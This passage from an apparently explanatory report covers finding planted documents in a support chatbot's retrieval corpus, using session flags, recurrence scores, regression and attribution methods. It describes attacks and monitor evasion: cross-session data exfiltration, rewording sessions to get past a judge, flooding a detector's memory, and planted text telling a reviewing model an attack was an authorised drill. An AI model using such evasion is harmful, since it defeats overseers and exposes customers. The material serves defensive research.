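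PIShield is more worrying for Brackwell because it misses more of the attacks that harm customers. The evidence covers only two mid-sized models and one prompt format, and Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, had to adapt some of the methods to fit that format.

Detectors can also learn the wrong cue. Standard tests of such probes take many of their harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a probe can then score well by picking up the position, length or format of the text. On real traffic, it raises false alarms whenever harmless text shares those features. Companies use probes as a fast first filter before a check by a language model, which takes about a second per item. Brackwell can run the slower check on everything the probe flags, because the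 recurrence count doesn't need a label before the customer gets an answer.

Another signal helps when an attacker plants several texts at once. TRACE, the method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), finds the tokens that most influence the model's prediction and flags the retrieved set if the same tokens recur across documents. It would be of little use against a single planted forum post because it relies on this repetition.

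### Forbidden actions, complaints and reviewers

Some attacks leave evidence in what the system does. A rule can flag any session in which the chatbot tries to email an outside address or open another customer's order, even if a permission check blocks the attempt. Such rules should produce few false flags if Brackwell writes them narrowly. They miss attacks whose only harm is a false statement, although another rule could compare phone numbers and links in answers with an approved list. That rule would catch the forum post's number on the first day. A user can also trigger these rules by typing hostile instructions, so someone still has to check the user's message before counting the session as attacked.

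Complaints come from the people harmed, but many victims never notice the harm. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studied injections that leave no visible trace in an agent's final response. They typically succeed when the agent carries out the attacker's instruction and then returns to the user's task. An attack designed to cause this behavior had the highest rate of hidden successes on all four models tested. The experiments covered only single exchanges, so a user might still notice later in a longer conversation.

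Brackwell's victims may not complain until a strange charge appears on a card statement, weeks after the session. Customers also complain about ordinary mistakes, and nearly a quarter of the answers in Naveed and colleagues' tests were wrong even without an attack. Anyone can file a complaint, including someone who wants a legitimate document removed.

Human review is the best of these labels for false facts because a reviewer can compare the answer with the real returns policy, but it takes a lot of time. In the earlier example, Brackwell's reviewers could read all 230 flagged sessions and set aside most of the false flags. The ten missed attacks are much harder to find because they are among 19,770 unflagged sessions, and reviewers picking sessions at random would read about 2,000 for each attack they found. Brackwell can therefore estimate f from a modest sample, but it will probably need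 to stage its own attacks to estimate m.

The system can flag a session when any label marks it as attacked, which misses fewer attacked sessions (lower m) but flags more clean ones (higher f). Requiring two labels to agree has the opposite effect. The system should store each label separately, with the detector's version and the date, so that it can recount the attacked sessions if a label proves unreliable.

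### Attacks that no single session reveals

All these labels assume that an attacked session looks wrong on its own. An attacker can get around this by splitting the attack across sessions. At Brackwell, closed support tickets enter the corpus, so text from one conversation can influence another months later.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for split attacks. Each version, or split, has 54 multi-session scenarios: 26 attacks of different types, 14 plainly harmless scenarios, and 14 harmless ones that resemble an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Every scenario comes with a policy that defines a violation. In one attack, a supposed engineer uses separate sessions to ask what data sources exist, ask what the configuration files contain, and request a summary of one file. Later sessions ask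 the agent to encode the summary and send it to an outside address.

Three detectors, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to identify the attacks:

- The per-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy.
- The full-log reader gets every message from every session, in order, in a single prompt.
- The memory reader gets a store of at most 50 fragments, which a ranking algorithm selects as the most surprising.

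For the harder split, Azarafrooz took the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword each one up to six times to get it past the judge. The rewriter had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. It got 90 of the 113 sessions past the judge. The harmless scenarios stayed the same, so each detector's false alarms are identical on both splits.

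| Detector | Attacks caught, first split | Attacks caught, harder split | False alarms, plain | False alarms, attack-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The per-session judge and the full-log reader both lost nearly half their recall. On the harder split, the judge found nothing in 12 attacks, and the full-log reader recovered only five of them. The full-log reader also missed six attacks in which the judge still caught a session. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages get lost among many harmless ones. The longest log filled about 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space was not the cause. The memory reader removes much of the harmless material by selecting fragments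 first.

The counts are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 54% to 86% for the memory reader's 19 catches and from 35% to 71% for the judge's 14. Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI, acknowledges that such intervals overlap and calls the results directional. The scenarios are synthetic, and all the detectors and the rewriter come from one model family. The memory reader also had its own system prompt, and the rewriter's task was to get past the judge, not the memory. Attack scenarios averaged only 26 messages, far fewer than a help desk handles in a day.

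Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, later compared similar detectors on a Gemini model. Their 336 scenarios mixed attacks, in which a user pursues a harmful goal over several sessions, with other cases such as ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A per-session detector caught 45% of the attacks, and one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages in memory caught 72%. But an attacker could fill that memory with copies. In a separate sample, repeating one attack session's messages 25 times lowered recall from 59% to 43%. The gain from selecting messages across sessions therefore seems to carry over to another model family, but so far only against attackers who don't target the selection.

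Attackers can also use text in the logs to manipulate a language model that reads them. CSTM-Bench includes messages that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the reviewing model once the log joins them. Other messages claim that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill and ask the model to withdraw its alert. If Brackwell uses a model to label sessions, the planted forum post could contain instructions for that model too.

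In these benchmarks the hostile fragments arrive in users' messages, so the tests do not measure how well anything detects planted documents. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Its method links sessions from one attacker by their tool use and writing style, and it reached an AUC of 0.82, while adapted per-session detectors stayed near chance. At Brackwell, the person typing is usually the victim, and victims of the same post don't share a writing style that could link their sessions.

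A verdict on a group of sessions also does not show which of them to flag. The attacks in CSTM-Bench average 24 sessions, of which only about four contain part of the attack. If Brackwell flagged the whole group, roughly five in six flags would be false, so it would need to pick out the sessions that contain part of the attack before using them in the recurrence count.

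## Scoring documents by how often they recur in attacked sessions

Once Brackwell has labelled its sessions, it can find the documents that recur in the flagged ones mostly by counting. Choosing what to compare the counts with is the hard part.

### Counting flags for one document

Suppose the log holds 10,000 sessions, and the system retrieved the planted forum post, P, in 40 of them. Those 40 were the only sessions attacked. Brackwell's detector catches 80% of attacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 1% is an assumption, and a real figure can be hard to find. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, and 12 of them gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

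The detector therefore flags 32 attacked sessions and about 100 harmless ones. Sorting all the sessions by whether they used P and whether they got a flag gives four counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P retrieved | a = 32 | b = 8 | 40 |
| P not retrieved | c = 100 | d = 9,860 | 9,960 |
| Total | 132 | 9,868 | 10,000 |

The simplest score is the raw count, a, which is 32 for P. But popular documents can also get high counts. Suppose the system retrieved the router setup guide in 3,000 sessions, none of them attacked. False flags alone would give it a count of about 30, almost the same as P's. The returns policy appears in all 40 attacked sessions and in 1,960 harmless ones, so its count is about 52 and it ranks first.

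Dividing a document's flagged sessions by its total sessions fixes this. The resulting flag rate, a/(a + b), is 80% for P, 1% for the setup guide and 2.6% for the returns policy.

To judge whether a rate is high, Brackwell can compare it with the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that got a flag. Here that is 132 in 10,000, or 1.32%. Dividing the flag rate by the base rate gives the lift:

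lift = [a/(a + b)] / [(a + c)/(a + b + c + d)].

P has a lift of 61, so its sessions are flagged 61 times as often as the average session. The returns policy has a lift of 2, and the setup guide has a lift of 0.8.

Like the returns policy, a pattern that appears in every attack can be nearly useless for finding attacks if it is also common in harmless sessions. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which an AI agent reads a planted instruction or address from its memory and then sends data to the attacker. In the main tests, where the log recorded every memory read, all 289 successful attacks showed a read followed by a send. Across 13 models, 25% to 58% of harmless sessions showed the same pattern, since people also ask agents to look something up and email it to someone. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer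 than 4% of the sessions with the pattern would be attacks.

### Two formulas from software testing

Programmers have a similar problem when some of a program's tests fail and they don't know which line is at fault. Spectrum-based fault localisation, a family of methods for this problem, records which parts of the program each test ran and ranks the parts by how closely their use matches the failures. These methods can be applied to RAG by treating each session as a test, each document as a part of the program and each flag as a failure.

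Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) already use one half of this analogy in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*. They treat a retrieved passage like a line of code that has run, and measure how much of a corpus a set of test questions reaches. The other half, which concerns failures, is weaker. Naveed and colleagues point out that fault localisation normally starts from a known failure, which a RAG pipeline in production does not provide. Brackwell has only its flags, about three-quarters of which are wrong in this example.

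Two of the best-known formulas are Tarantula and Ochiai. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, give both in terms of the same four counts:

Tarantula = [a/(a + c)] / [a/(a + c) + b/(b + d)]

Ochiai = a / √[(a + c)(a + b)]

Tarantula computes the share of flagged sessions that used the document and the share of unflagged sessions that used it, then divides the first share by the sum of the two. For P, the shares are 32/132 = 0.242 and 8/9,868 = 0.0008, which give a score of 0.997. For the setup guide, they are 30/132 = 0.227 and 2,970/9,868 = 0.301, which give 0.43. A document whose flag rate equals the base rate scores 0.5.

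Flag rate, lift and Tarantula give documents different scores but the same ranking, because each score rises with the ratio of a to b. Tarantula only rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

Ochiai does change it. The Ochiai score is the geometric mean of the document's flag rate and the share of all flagged sessions that the document accounts for. P has a flag rate of 80% and accounts for 24% of the flagged sessions, so its score is √(0.80 × 0.242) = 0.44. The setup guide scores 0.05.

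The difference matters most for a document with a short history. Suppose the system used a manual page in only one session, and the detector flagged that session by mistake. The page's flag rate is 100% and its Tarantula score is 1, which puts it above P. Its Ochiai score is only 0.09, because the page appears in only one of the 132 flagged sessions.

The Ochiai score has the opposite weakness. If an attacker planted a second post that appeared in only five customers' sessions, and the detector flagged four of them, the post's flag rate would match P's but its Ochiai score would be about 0.15, because most of the flagged sessions would come from the larger attack.

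Pouget and colleagues say that no single formula is best and recommend using several. They applied four formulas to AI agents that play games and control simulated devices, to find which of an agent's decisions mattered. To check a ranking, they kept the agent's own choices in the top-ranked situations and used a simple default action everywhere else. The agents often did nearly as well with the default in 90% of situations. Ranking situations by how often they arose gave poor results, which is some evidence against trusting raw counts.

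In *VoxelSBFL*, a more recent study, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) found a weaker signal. They divided the space around a robot arm into small cubes and scored each cube by how often the arm passed through it in failed attempts to pick up an object. They compared 34 scoring formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts. The best two reached an AUC of 0.70 at telling failed attempts from successful ones, while the best alternative method, which measures unsteady movement, reached 0.66.

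A planted document is probably easier to find than a bad region of space, because the forum post is the source of the false phone number, while no single cube makes a robot drop a can. But in both cases the scores measure only association, so a high score gives Brackwell a reason to read a document but doesn't prove that the document did any harm.

### Documents with little or no history

Brackwell can reduce the problem of the manual page by treating every document as if it already had some ordinary history. Let r be the base rate, and let m be a number of imaginary sessions in which the document collected flags at that rate. The smoothed flag rate is

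(a + m·r) / (a + b + m).

With m = 20 and r = 1.32%, the manual page, which was flagged in its only session, scores (1 + 0.26)/21, or 6%, instead of 100%. P's score falls from 80% to 54%. The setup guide's score stays at 1% because adding 20 imaginary sessions to 3,000 real ones barely changes it.

A larger m suppresses more chance results but makes a new planted document slower to stand out. If three of P's first four sessions were flagged, its raw rate would be 75% and its smoothed rate 14%. Brackwell can set m from its own records by checking how much flag rates vary among documents it trusts. If they vary little, an unusual rate after a few sessions is probably due to chance, and m should be large.

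If the system has never retrieved a document, Brackwell should list it as unscored. The Tarantula formula gives 0/0 for such a document, and smoothing gives it the base rate, which makes it look average. Kanwal and colleagues likewise give no score to a cube that the robot never visited, because a score would imply evidence that doesn't exist. A great many documents may go unscored, since users' questions can keep retrieving the same few popular ones.

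The table gives the scores for these documents and for one more, an old support ticket.

| Document | Sessions | Flags | Flag rate | Lift | Tarantula | Ochiai | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post P | 40 | 32 | 80% | 61 | 0.997 | 0.44 | 54% |
| Old ticket | 50 | 28 | 56% | 42 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Manual page | 1 | 1 | 100% | 76 | 1 | 0.09 | 6% |
| Returns policy | 2,000 | 52 | 2.6% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 2.6% |
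| Setup guide | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1% |

### Innocent documents that the system fetches with a planted one

The old ticket is not poisoned, but every score places it close to P. It describes a customer who returned an opened router, so the retriever fetches it for the same questions as P. It appeared with P in 35 sessions and without P in 15. The detector flagged 28 of the 35 shared sessions, and all 28 count against the ticket.

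Harmless lines in a program can also score high because they run alongside a faulty one. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate Tarantula with a short program that calculates a fee and has one wrong line. That line runs only after a check on the size of the payment, so both failing tests also run the check. The wrong line scores 1, and the harmless check scores lower, at 0.75, only because one passing test ran it without reaching the wrong line.

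Brackwell can look for the same kind of evidence by splitting the sessions according to which of the two documents they used:

| | P retrieved | P not retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket retrieved | 28 flags in 35 sessions (80%) | 0 flags in 15 sessions |
| Ticket not retrieved | 4 flags in 5 sessions (80%) | about 99 flags in 9,945 sessions (1%) |

Adding P raises the flag rate from about 1% to 80%, with or without the ticket. The ticket doesn't raise the rate whether P is present or absent, so the evidence suggests that P causes the flags and the ticket does not.

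The 15 sessions without P show which document was planted. If the ticket were planted and P innocent, each of those sessions would have an 80% chance of being flagged, and the chance of no flags in all 15 would be far below one in a billion. Even three such sessions would be fairly convincing, because the chance of no flags would be under 1%. If the detector caught only 20% of attacked sessions, Brackwell would need 14 sessions to get that chance below 5%.

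A regression makes this comparison for many documents at once. Let p(s) be the probability that session s gets a flag, and let x_d(s) be 1 if the session used document d and 0 if it did not. A logistic regression fits

log[p(s)/(1 − p(s))] = β₀ + Σ β_d x_d(s),

where the sum runs over the documents. The coefficient β_d measures how much document d changes the odds of a flag while the other documents in the session stay the same. If Brackwell fits the ticket alone, its coefficient is 4.8, which is very high. With both documents in the model, P gets about 6.0 and the ticket about 0.

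Fitting every document in the corpus this way is impractical. With 100,000 documents and 10,000 sessions, the regression has more coefficients than sessions, so many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Brackwell could add a penalty that keeps coefficients small unless the data strongly support them. A simpler option would be to shortlist documents by their smoothed rate or Ochiai score and run the regression on those, along with the documents that often appear beside them.

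No calculation can separate the effects of two documents that always appear together. If the ticket had appeared in the same 40 sessions as P and no others, both would have 32 flags in 40 sessions. The regression would fit equally well whether it assigned the whole effect to either document or divided it between them. Some penalties divide it evenly and others pick one document somewhat arbitrarily, so a clear-looking result could be meaningless. Brackwell would then have to read both documents or test which of them caused a particular answer.

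Brackwell could also create the missing comparison. Pouget and colleagues randomly replaced some of the agents' actions with the default, which gave them runs with and without each decision. Brackwell could similarly replay old questions and leave out one of the two documents at random. Doing this in live sessions would be irresponsible, since half the customers would still get a document that the company already suspects.

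The comparison can also make a document that the attacker wrote look harmless. Thornton's attack plants two documents that work together: a "sleeper", which looks legitimate and helps connect ordinary subjects with the attack, and a "trigger", which contains the harmful instructions. Given the sleeper without the trigger, none of the five models tested produced malicious output. Sessions that included the sleeper but not the trigger would therefore look clean in Brackwell's log, and a regression would treat the sleeper much like the old ticket. The admission records might still show that both documents came from the same source.

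Finally, the regression models flags rather than attacks, so it cannot show that a page is harmless if the page always triggers the text classifier. Brackwell has to check the reasons for the flags to find that out.

### Chance results among many documents

A rare coincidence becomes likely when Brackwell scores a large corpus. Take 100,000 innocent documents that the system used five times each. At five documents per session, that is 100,000 sessions, or five months of traffic for Brackwell. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of sessions, independently of which documents they used, the number of flags on a document follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least k flags in n sessions at false-flag rate f is

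P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from k to n.

For n = 5 and f = 0.01, the chance of two or more flags is 0.00098, and the chance of three or more is 0.00001. Multiplied by 100,000 documents, that gives:

- about 98 innocent documents with at least two flags
- about one with at least three flags

A document flagged in two of five sessions has a flag rate of 40% and a Tarantula score above 0.98. Reviewers could still read 98 documents in a few days, but they would be looking for one planted post that may not exist.

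Lowering the false-flag rate tenfold, to f = 0.1%, removes 99% of the innocent documents that reach two flags, because each of them needs two separate mistakes. Only about one such document remains. Kumar and Sahaym found that one document filter produced 10% false positives at a threshold that should have produced 1%. If the session detector also had a rate of 10%, about 860 innocent documents would reach three flags.

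A fixed number of flags is a poor threshold when some documents are much more popular than others, since the setup guide collects 30 by chance. Brackwell can instead calculate P(X ≥ k) for each document from its session and flag counts. This probability is about one-half for the setup guide, so its 30 flags are unremarkable, but about one in 100,000 for a document with three flags in five sessions. If Brackwell reviews only documents with a probability below one in 100,000, it should expect at most about one false suspect per 100,000 documents.

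These figures assume that false flags fall on sessions at random, but in practice they cluster. The clearest case is a text classifier that repeats its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags every session that contains any of 200 harmless documents, out of 100,000 in total, and makes no other errors. Those 200 documents appear in about 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions, so the false-flag rate is still 1%. But each of them now has five flags in five sessions. If the errors were independent, the expected number of such documents would be 0.00001.

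Milder clustering also leads to repeated flags on innocent documents. For example, a tenth of the documents might concern late refunds, where unhappy customers file complaints in 5% of harmless sessions, while a lower rate elsewhere keeps the average at 1%. About 250 innocent documents would then reach two flags, and about 12 would reach three.

Brackwell can correct for subject by dividing a document's actual number of flags by the number expected if each of its sessions had the usual flag rate for its subject. A refund page with 20 flags in 400 sessions has a lift of nearly 4 over the general base rate. But if 5% of all sessions about refunds are flagged, the expected number is also 20 and the ratio is 1.

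This works only if the subject is reasonably broad. If Brackwell treated questions about returning opened routers as their own subject, the planted post's victims would raise the expected number, and the post would look ordinary. Brackwell should also count each customer only once per document, because five sessions from one customer about the same refund are not independent evidence.

Clusters caused by the text itself need a different remedy. Brackwell can calculate the score twice, once with the text classifier's flags and once with only complaints and forbidden actions. A document that scores high only when the flags are included has probably confused the classifier, although it could also contain a hidden instruction that the model ignored.

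### How long a planted document takes to stand out

The method can identify a planted document only after the document has been used in attacks. If the detector catches a share h of attacked sessions, a planted document collects k flags after k/h attacked sessions on average. Three flags take about four attacked sessions when h is 80% and 15 when it is 20%.

Those are averages, and the wait can be much longer. With 20% detection, there is a 40% chance that the document has fewer than three flags after 15 attacked sessions. Brackwell would need 25 attacked sessions to be 90% sure of getting three flags. With 80% detection, five sessions are enough.

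Three flags are also weaker evidence when they are spread over more sessions. An innocent document would almost never get three flags in four sessions by chance. But if the system had used each of the 100,000 innocent documents 15 times, about 42 of them would have three flags or more. To keep the expected number of false suspects below one, Brackwell would need about five flags in 25 sessions. A fourfold drop in detection, from 80% to 20%, therefore multiplies the number of victims by about six.

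Accepting two flags would shorten the average wait from about four attacked sessions to two or three with the better detector, and from 15 to 10 with the worse one. However, staff would have to review more innocent documents. For a help desk, the extra work might be worthwhile if a review takes two minutes, but it would be harder to justify if each one required a specialist.

How long this takes depends on how often customers ask the question that the attacker targets. If three customers a day receive the false number, four attacked sessions take less than two days and 25 take just over a week. A post about an obscure firmware fault might reach only one customer a week, so four sessions would take about a month and 25 nearly half a year. Flags based on complaints can take weeks longer.

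Planted text may well last long enough to recur across attacked sessions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 93% of the injected web pages they could trace in archives already carried an injection three months earlier, although the sample favours long-lived cases.

Brackwell could shorten the wait by asking the system questions itself. Kim and colleagues developed a method that finds passages no test question has retrieved, has a language model write questions aimed at them, and runs those questions through the retriever. On medical and financial documents, it reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as random selection. They built it to find retrieval faults, but the same questions would make the system retrieve planted documents before any customer's question did. Test sessions produce no complaints, so Brackwell would have to rely on the automatic labels for them.

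### Counting retrievals without session labels

No published study appears to have tested the whole method, from imperfect session flags to a ranked list of suspect documents. Park and colleagues ran the closest test across sessions, but they did not look at shared documents. Other researchers have counted how often a system retrieves each document without using labels showing which sessions were attacked, and their results show how much the labels might add.

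One approach looks for hubs, items that a retriever returns for unusually many different questions. Some hubs arise naturally, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a few points are close to very many others. An attacker can also build a hub, so that the retriever returns a single planted item for thousands of unrelated questions.

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner for such items. It works as follows:

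1. It creates 10,000 artificial queries. Half are the vectors of randomly chosen items, and half are the centres of clusters of similar items.
2. It retrieves the 20 nearest items for each query and adds to each item's total, with more weight for a higher rank or a closer match.
3. It measures how far each total lies above the median, in units of the typical distance from the median. A few extreme hubs would distort an ordinary average and standard deviation, but they hardly affect these measures.
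4. It adds further checks, including whether an item's queries come from many unrelated subjects.

The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections with about 5,000 items. The scanner ranked nine of the ten among its ten most suspicious items and all ten among its top 20, so half of the top 20 were false positives. In a collection of financial text, the five most suspicious items were the five planted hubs.

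They also scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. Every passage scored below 10, so a threshold of 10 would have produced no false alarms in this test. The planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17, but those scores came from the other collections.

These results are good when the planted document appears everywhere, but Brackwell's forum post appears in only 40 of 10,000 sessions, while the harmless setup guide appears in 3,000. A detector that counts only retrievals would rate the guide as far more suspicious than the post.

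Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs that targeted particular subjects and added 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. The harmless hubs filled all ten places on the scanner's list of suspects, so it found none of the planted ones. When the researchers used only queries on the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten. An operator who doesn't know which subject is targeted could scan each subject separately, but every extra scan produces more false positives. Habler and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics may miss an attack whose documents are rarely retrieved.

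Another defence uses the same idea to block hubs before they enter the corpus. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested a gate that compares each new document with 5,570 sample queries and rejects it if it would rank highly for too many of them. With the gate set to reject 1% of harmless documents, an attacker who placed a single document exactly at the position of a target question got past it for 50.6% of the questions tried. The gate worked best for questions on typical subjects and worst for unusual ones, which had few sample queries nearby.

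Some attacks plant a group of documents that together take over the results for one question. In a test of detectors for these attacks, the best classifier that used only the documents and sample queries caught 4.2% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. A detector that also used data on what users actually ask for caught all of them at the same false-positive rate. This supports monitoring documents in use as well as checking them on arrival. But these attacks filled many of the top ten results, and a single forum post would leave less evidence.

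The published score most like the recurrence score comes from Thornton, who calls it query pattern differential, or QPD. It compares how often a system retrieves document d for sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a login, with how often it does so for harmless ones:

QPD(d) = freq_sensitive(d) / [freq_sensitive(d) + freq_benign(d)].

If each frequency is a share of the questions of that type, this score is the Tarantula score with question type in place of the session flag. A score near 1 means the system retrieves the document almost only for sensitive questions.

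Thornton measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. QPD's best F1 was 0.63 on a collection of Wikipedia articles and 0.17 on one of security questions and answers. With a threshold that flagged one in 10,000 legitimate documents, QPD found 67% of the planted documents in the Wikipedia collection and 17% in the security collection.

Detection worked poorly on security documents because a legitimate article about recovering a locked account also comes up mainly for sensitive questions, so the type of question does little to separate it from a planted one. Flagging sessions by what went wrong might work better, because the legitimate article would appear in many unflagged sessions. The better result on Wikipedia is harder to interpret, since harmless questions also retrieved the planted documents at least half the time, which should have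 lowered their QPD scores. Thornton describes all these detection results as exploratory, and they rest on a small number of attacks.

The same study tried co-retrieval clustering, which flags documents that appear together unusually often. Its best F1 was 0.18 on Wikipedia and 0.003 on the security collection. Thornton's attacks used pairs of planted documents, so the method had a better chance than it would against a single post. It probably did poorly because honest documents on the same subject also appear together. At Brackwell, it would detect that the retriever often fetches the forum post and the old ticket for the same question, but it could not identify which one was planted.

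## Finding which retrieved passage caused a bad answer

If the retriever always fetches the planted forum post and the old support ticket together, Brackwell cannot tell by counting which one caused the bad answers. It can instead experiment on a single flagged answer, because its log holds the question, the passages and the model version. Working out which retrieved passage caused a particular bad answer or action is called attribution. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, classes attribution methods as traceback because operators use them after the bad answer has appeared.

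### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest test is leave-one-out: remove one passage from the prompt, rerun the model and compare. Let O be the bad answer, T the set of passages, and I the rest of the prompt. The score of passage i is the drop in the model's probability of producing O:

s(i) = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without i).

Suppose the model gives the false phone number with probability 0.90 when it has all five passages. Without the forum post, the probability falls to 0.01, so the post scores 0.89. Without the old ticket, the probability falls only to 0.89, so the ticket scores 0.01. Brackwell can therefore tell the two documents apart with six runs of the model, when 10,000 logged sessions might not be enough. If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, Brackwell can repeat each run several times and count how often the false number appears.

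Brackwell should test only for the false part of the answer. The chatbot also told the customer that she had 30 days, which came from the returns policy. Removing the policy would make the full answer less likely, so the policy would look partly responsible for the attack.

Leave-one-out fails when planted passages support the same answer. If the attacker adds a second reply with the same phone number and the retriever fetches both, removing either one leaves the other in the prompt, so the probability might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88. Each planted reply then scores 0.02, hardly more than the harmless ticket.

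In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question, retrieved 50 passages, and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. Only 24% to 34% of the passages picked by leave-one-out were planted, depending on the question set, compared with the roughly 10% that would have been expected from picking at random.

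Giving the model one passage at a time avoids the problem, because each planted text can then produce the false answer by itself. On the same questions, 75% to 87% of the passages this test flagged were planted. The test fails when planted texts work only together. In one such attack, one text stated the true fact but added that an entertainment magazine had reported something else, and a second text told the model to trust the magazine. The single-passage test found only 36% of these texts.

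### Asking a model to judge each passage

RAGForensics also examines passages separately, but it uses a language model's judgement instead of probabilities. That makes it suitable for commercial models that return only text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a loop that starts from a user's question and the wrong answer that the user reported:

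1. Retrieve the k passages closest to the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the reported answer and one of the passages, and ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, true or not. The model explains its view and then replies yes or no. Do this for every passage.
3. Set aside the passages that received a yes.
4. Retrieve again from the rest of the corpus, and repeat until k passages have received a no.

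Repetition matters because removing one planted passage can bring up another that ranked just below it. If an attacker planted 12 posts and the system retrieved five passages at a time, the first round could catch at most five of them.

It is sensible to tell the model to ignore whether the answer is true, since it may have no information about Brackwell's returns policy. But an honest passage that supports the reported answer will also produce a "yes". If Brackwell submitted the whole answer, including the 30 days, the loop could remove the policy along with the forum post.

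Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three public question sets and three attacks (two versions of PoisonedRAG and a planted instruction). They planted five texts per question, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and collected 50 wrong answers that matched the attacker's choice for each combination of question set and attack. RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the benign passages and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. An alternative method, asking the answering model which passages it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

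They also tried two ways of fooling the judge. In one, they added a claim to each planted text that it would lead the model to the correct answer, and accuracy was still at least 97.3%. In the other, they included the correct answer alongside the false one, and accuracy was at least 96.4%. Both were simple edits that weren't adjusted in response to the judge's output. An attacker with a copy of the judge could try many wordings and keep those that worked, much as the rewriter in Azarafrooz's benchmark did with the per-session judge.

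The choice of judge also affects the results. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* reran RAGForensics with three small open models as judges, and RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of the attacked questions, taking 5 to 17 seconds on each.

RAGForensics can also help the operator decide whether an attack took place. The operator removes the passages it identified as the cause and asks the original question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, those passages were not the cause, and the session may have been flagged by mistake.

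The method works only for targeted attacks, where the planted texts all lead to one answer the attacker chose. An attacker might instead plant texts that make the chatbot give random wrong answers about returns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reported answer would then contain too little information to identify the texts behind it.

### Combining three scores for each passage

The group that built RAGForensics later found a serious weakness in it. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. At Brackwell, such an attack might be a forum post that leads the chatbot to say it cannot discuss returns. On two of the question sets, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts. Across all five sets, the attacks still succeeded on 55% to 97% of the questions after the researchers deleted everything it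 had found. They think instructions inside the planted texts misled the judge. If so, the earlier tests of whether the judge could be fooled are less reassuring.

Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on a judge's opinion. It first decides how many passages to examine. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into blocks of k passages, and has the system answer the question from one block at a time. A language model checks whether each answer matches the reported one, and the search stops once half of the blocks tested so far have failed to reproduce the reported answer. When k is five and only the first block produces the false phone number, the search stops after two blocks, or ten passages. If the first two blocks produce it and the next two do not, the search stops after 20 passages.

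It then gives each passage u three scores:

- ES(u) is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question.
- SC(u) measures how well the passage fits the question. It is the average log probability that a small language model gives to the words of the question after reading the passage.
- GC(u) measures how strongly the passage supports the reported answer. It is the average log probability that the same model gives to the words of that answer after reading the passage and the question.

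The scores are on different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for the passages under examination. It then takes the mean:

RS(u) = [z_ES(u) + z_SC(u) + z_GC(u)] / 3.

The forum post might have z-scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.8, which average 1.3. A clause of the returns policy could be nearly as relevant to the question without supporting the false phone number. Its z-scores might be 0.8, 0.6 and −1.1, which average 0.1.

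Finally, the k-means clustering algorithm splits the passages into two groups by this average, and RAGOrigin labels the group with the higher averages as planted. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold, but k-means will split any set of passages in two, so RAGOrigin will label some as planted even when none were.

To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error came from the model. This check recognised 97% of the wrong answers they had collected without an attack. The check would be less useful to Brackwell when a genuine but outdated manual page causes the error, because the model could not give that answer without the page.

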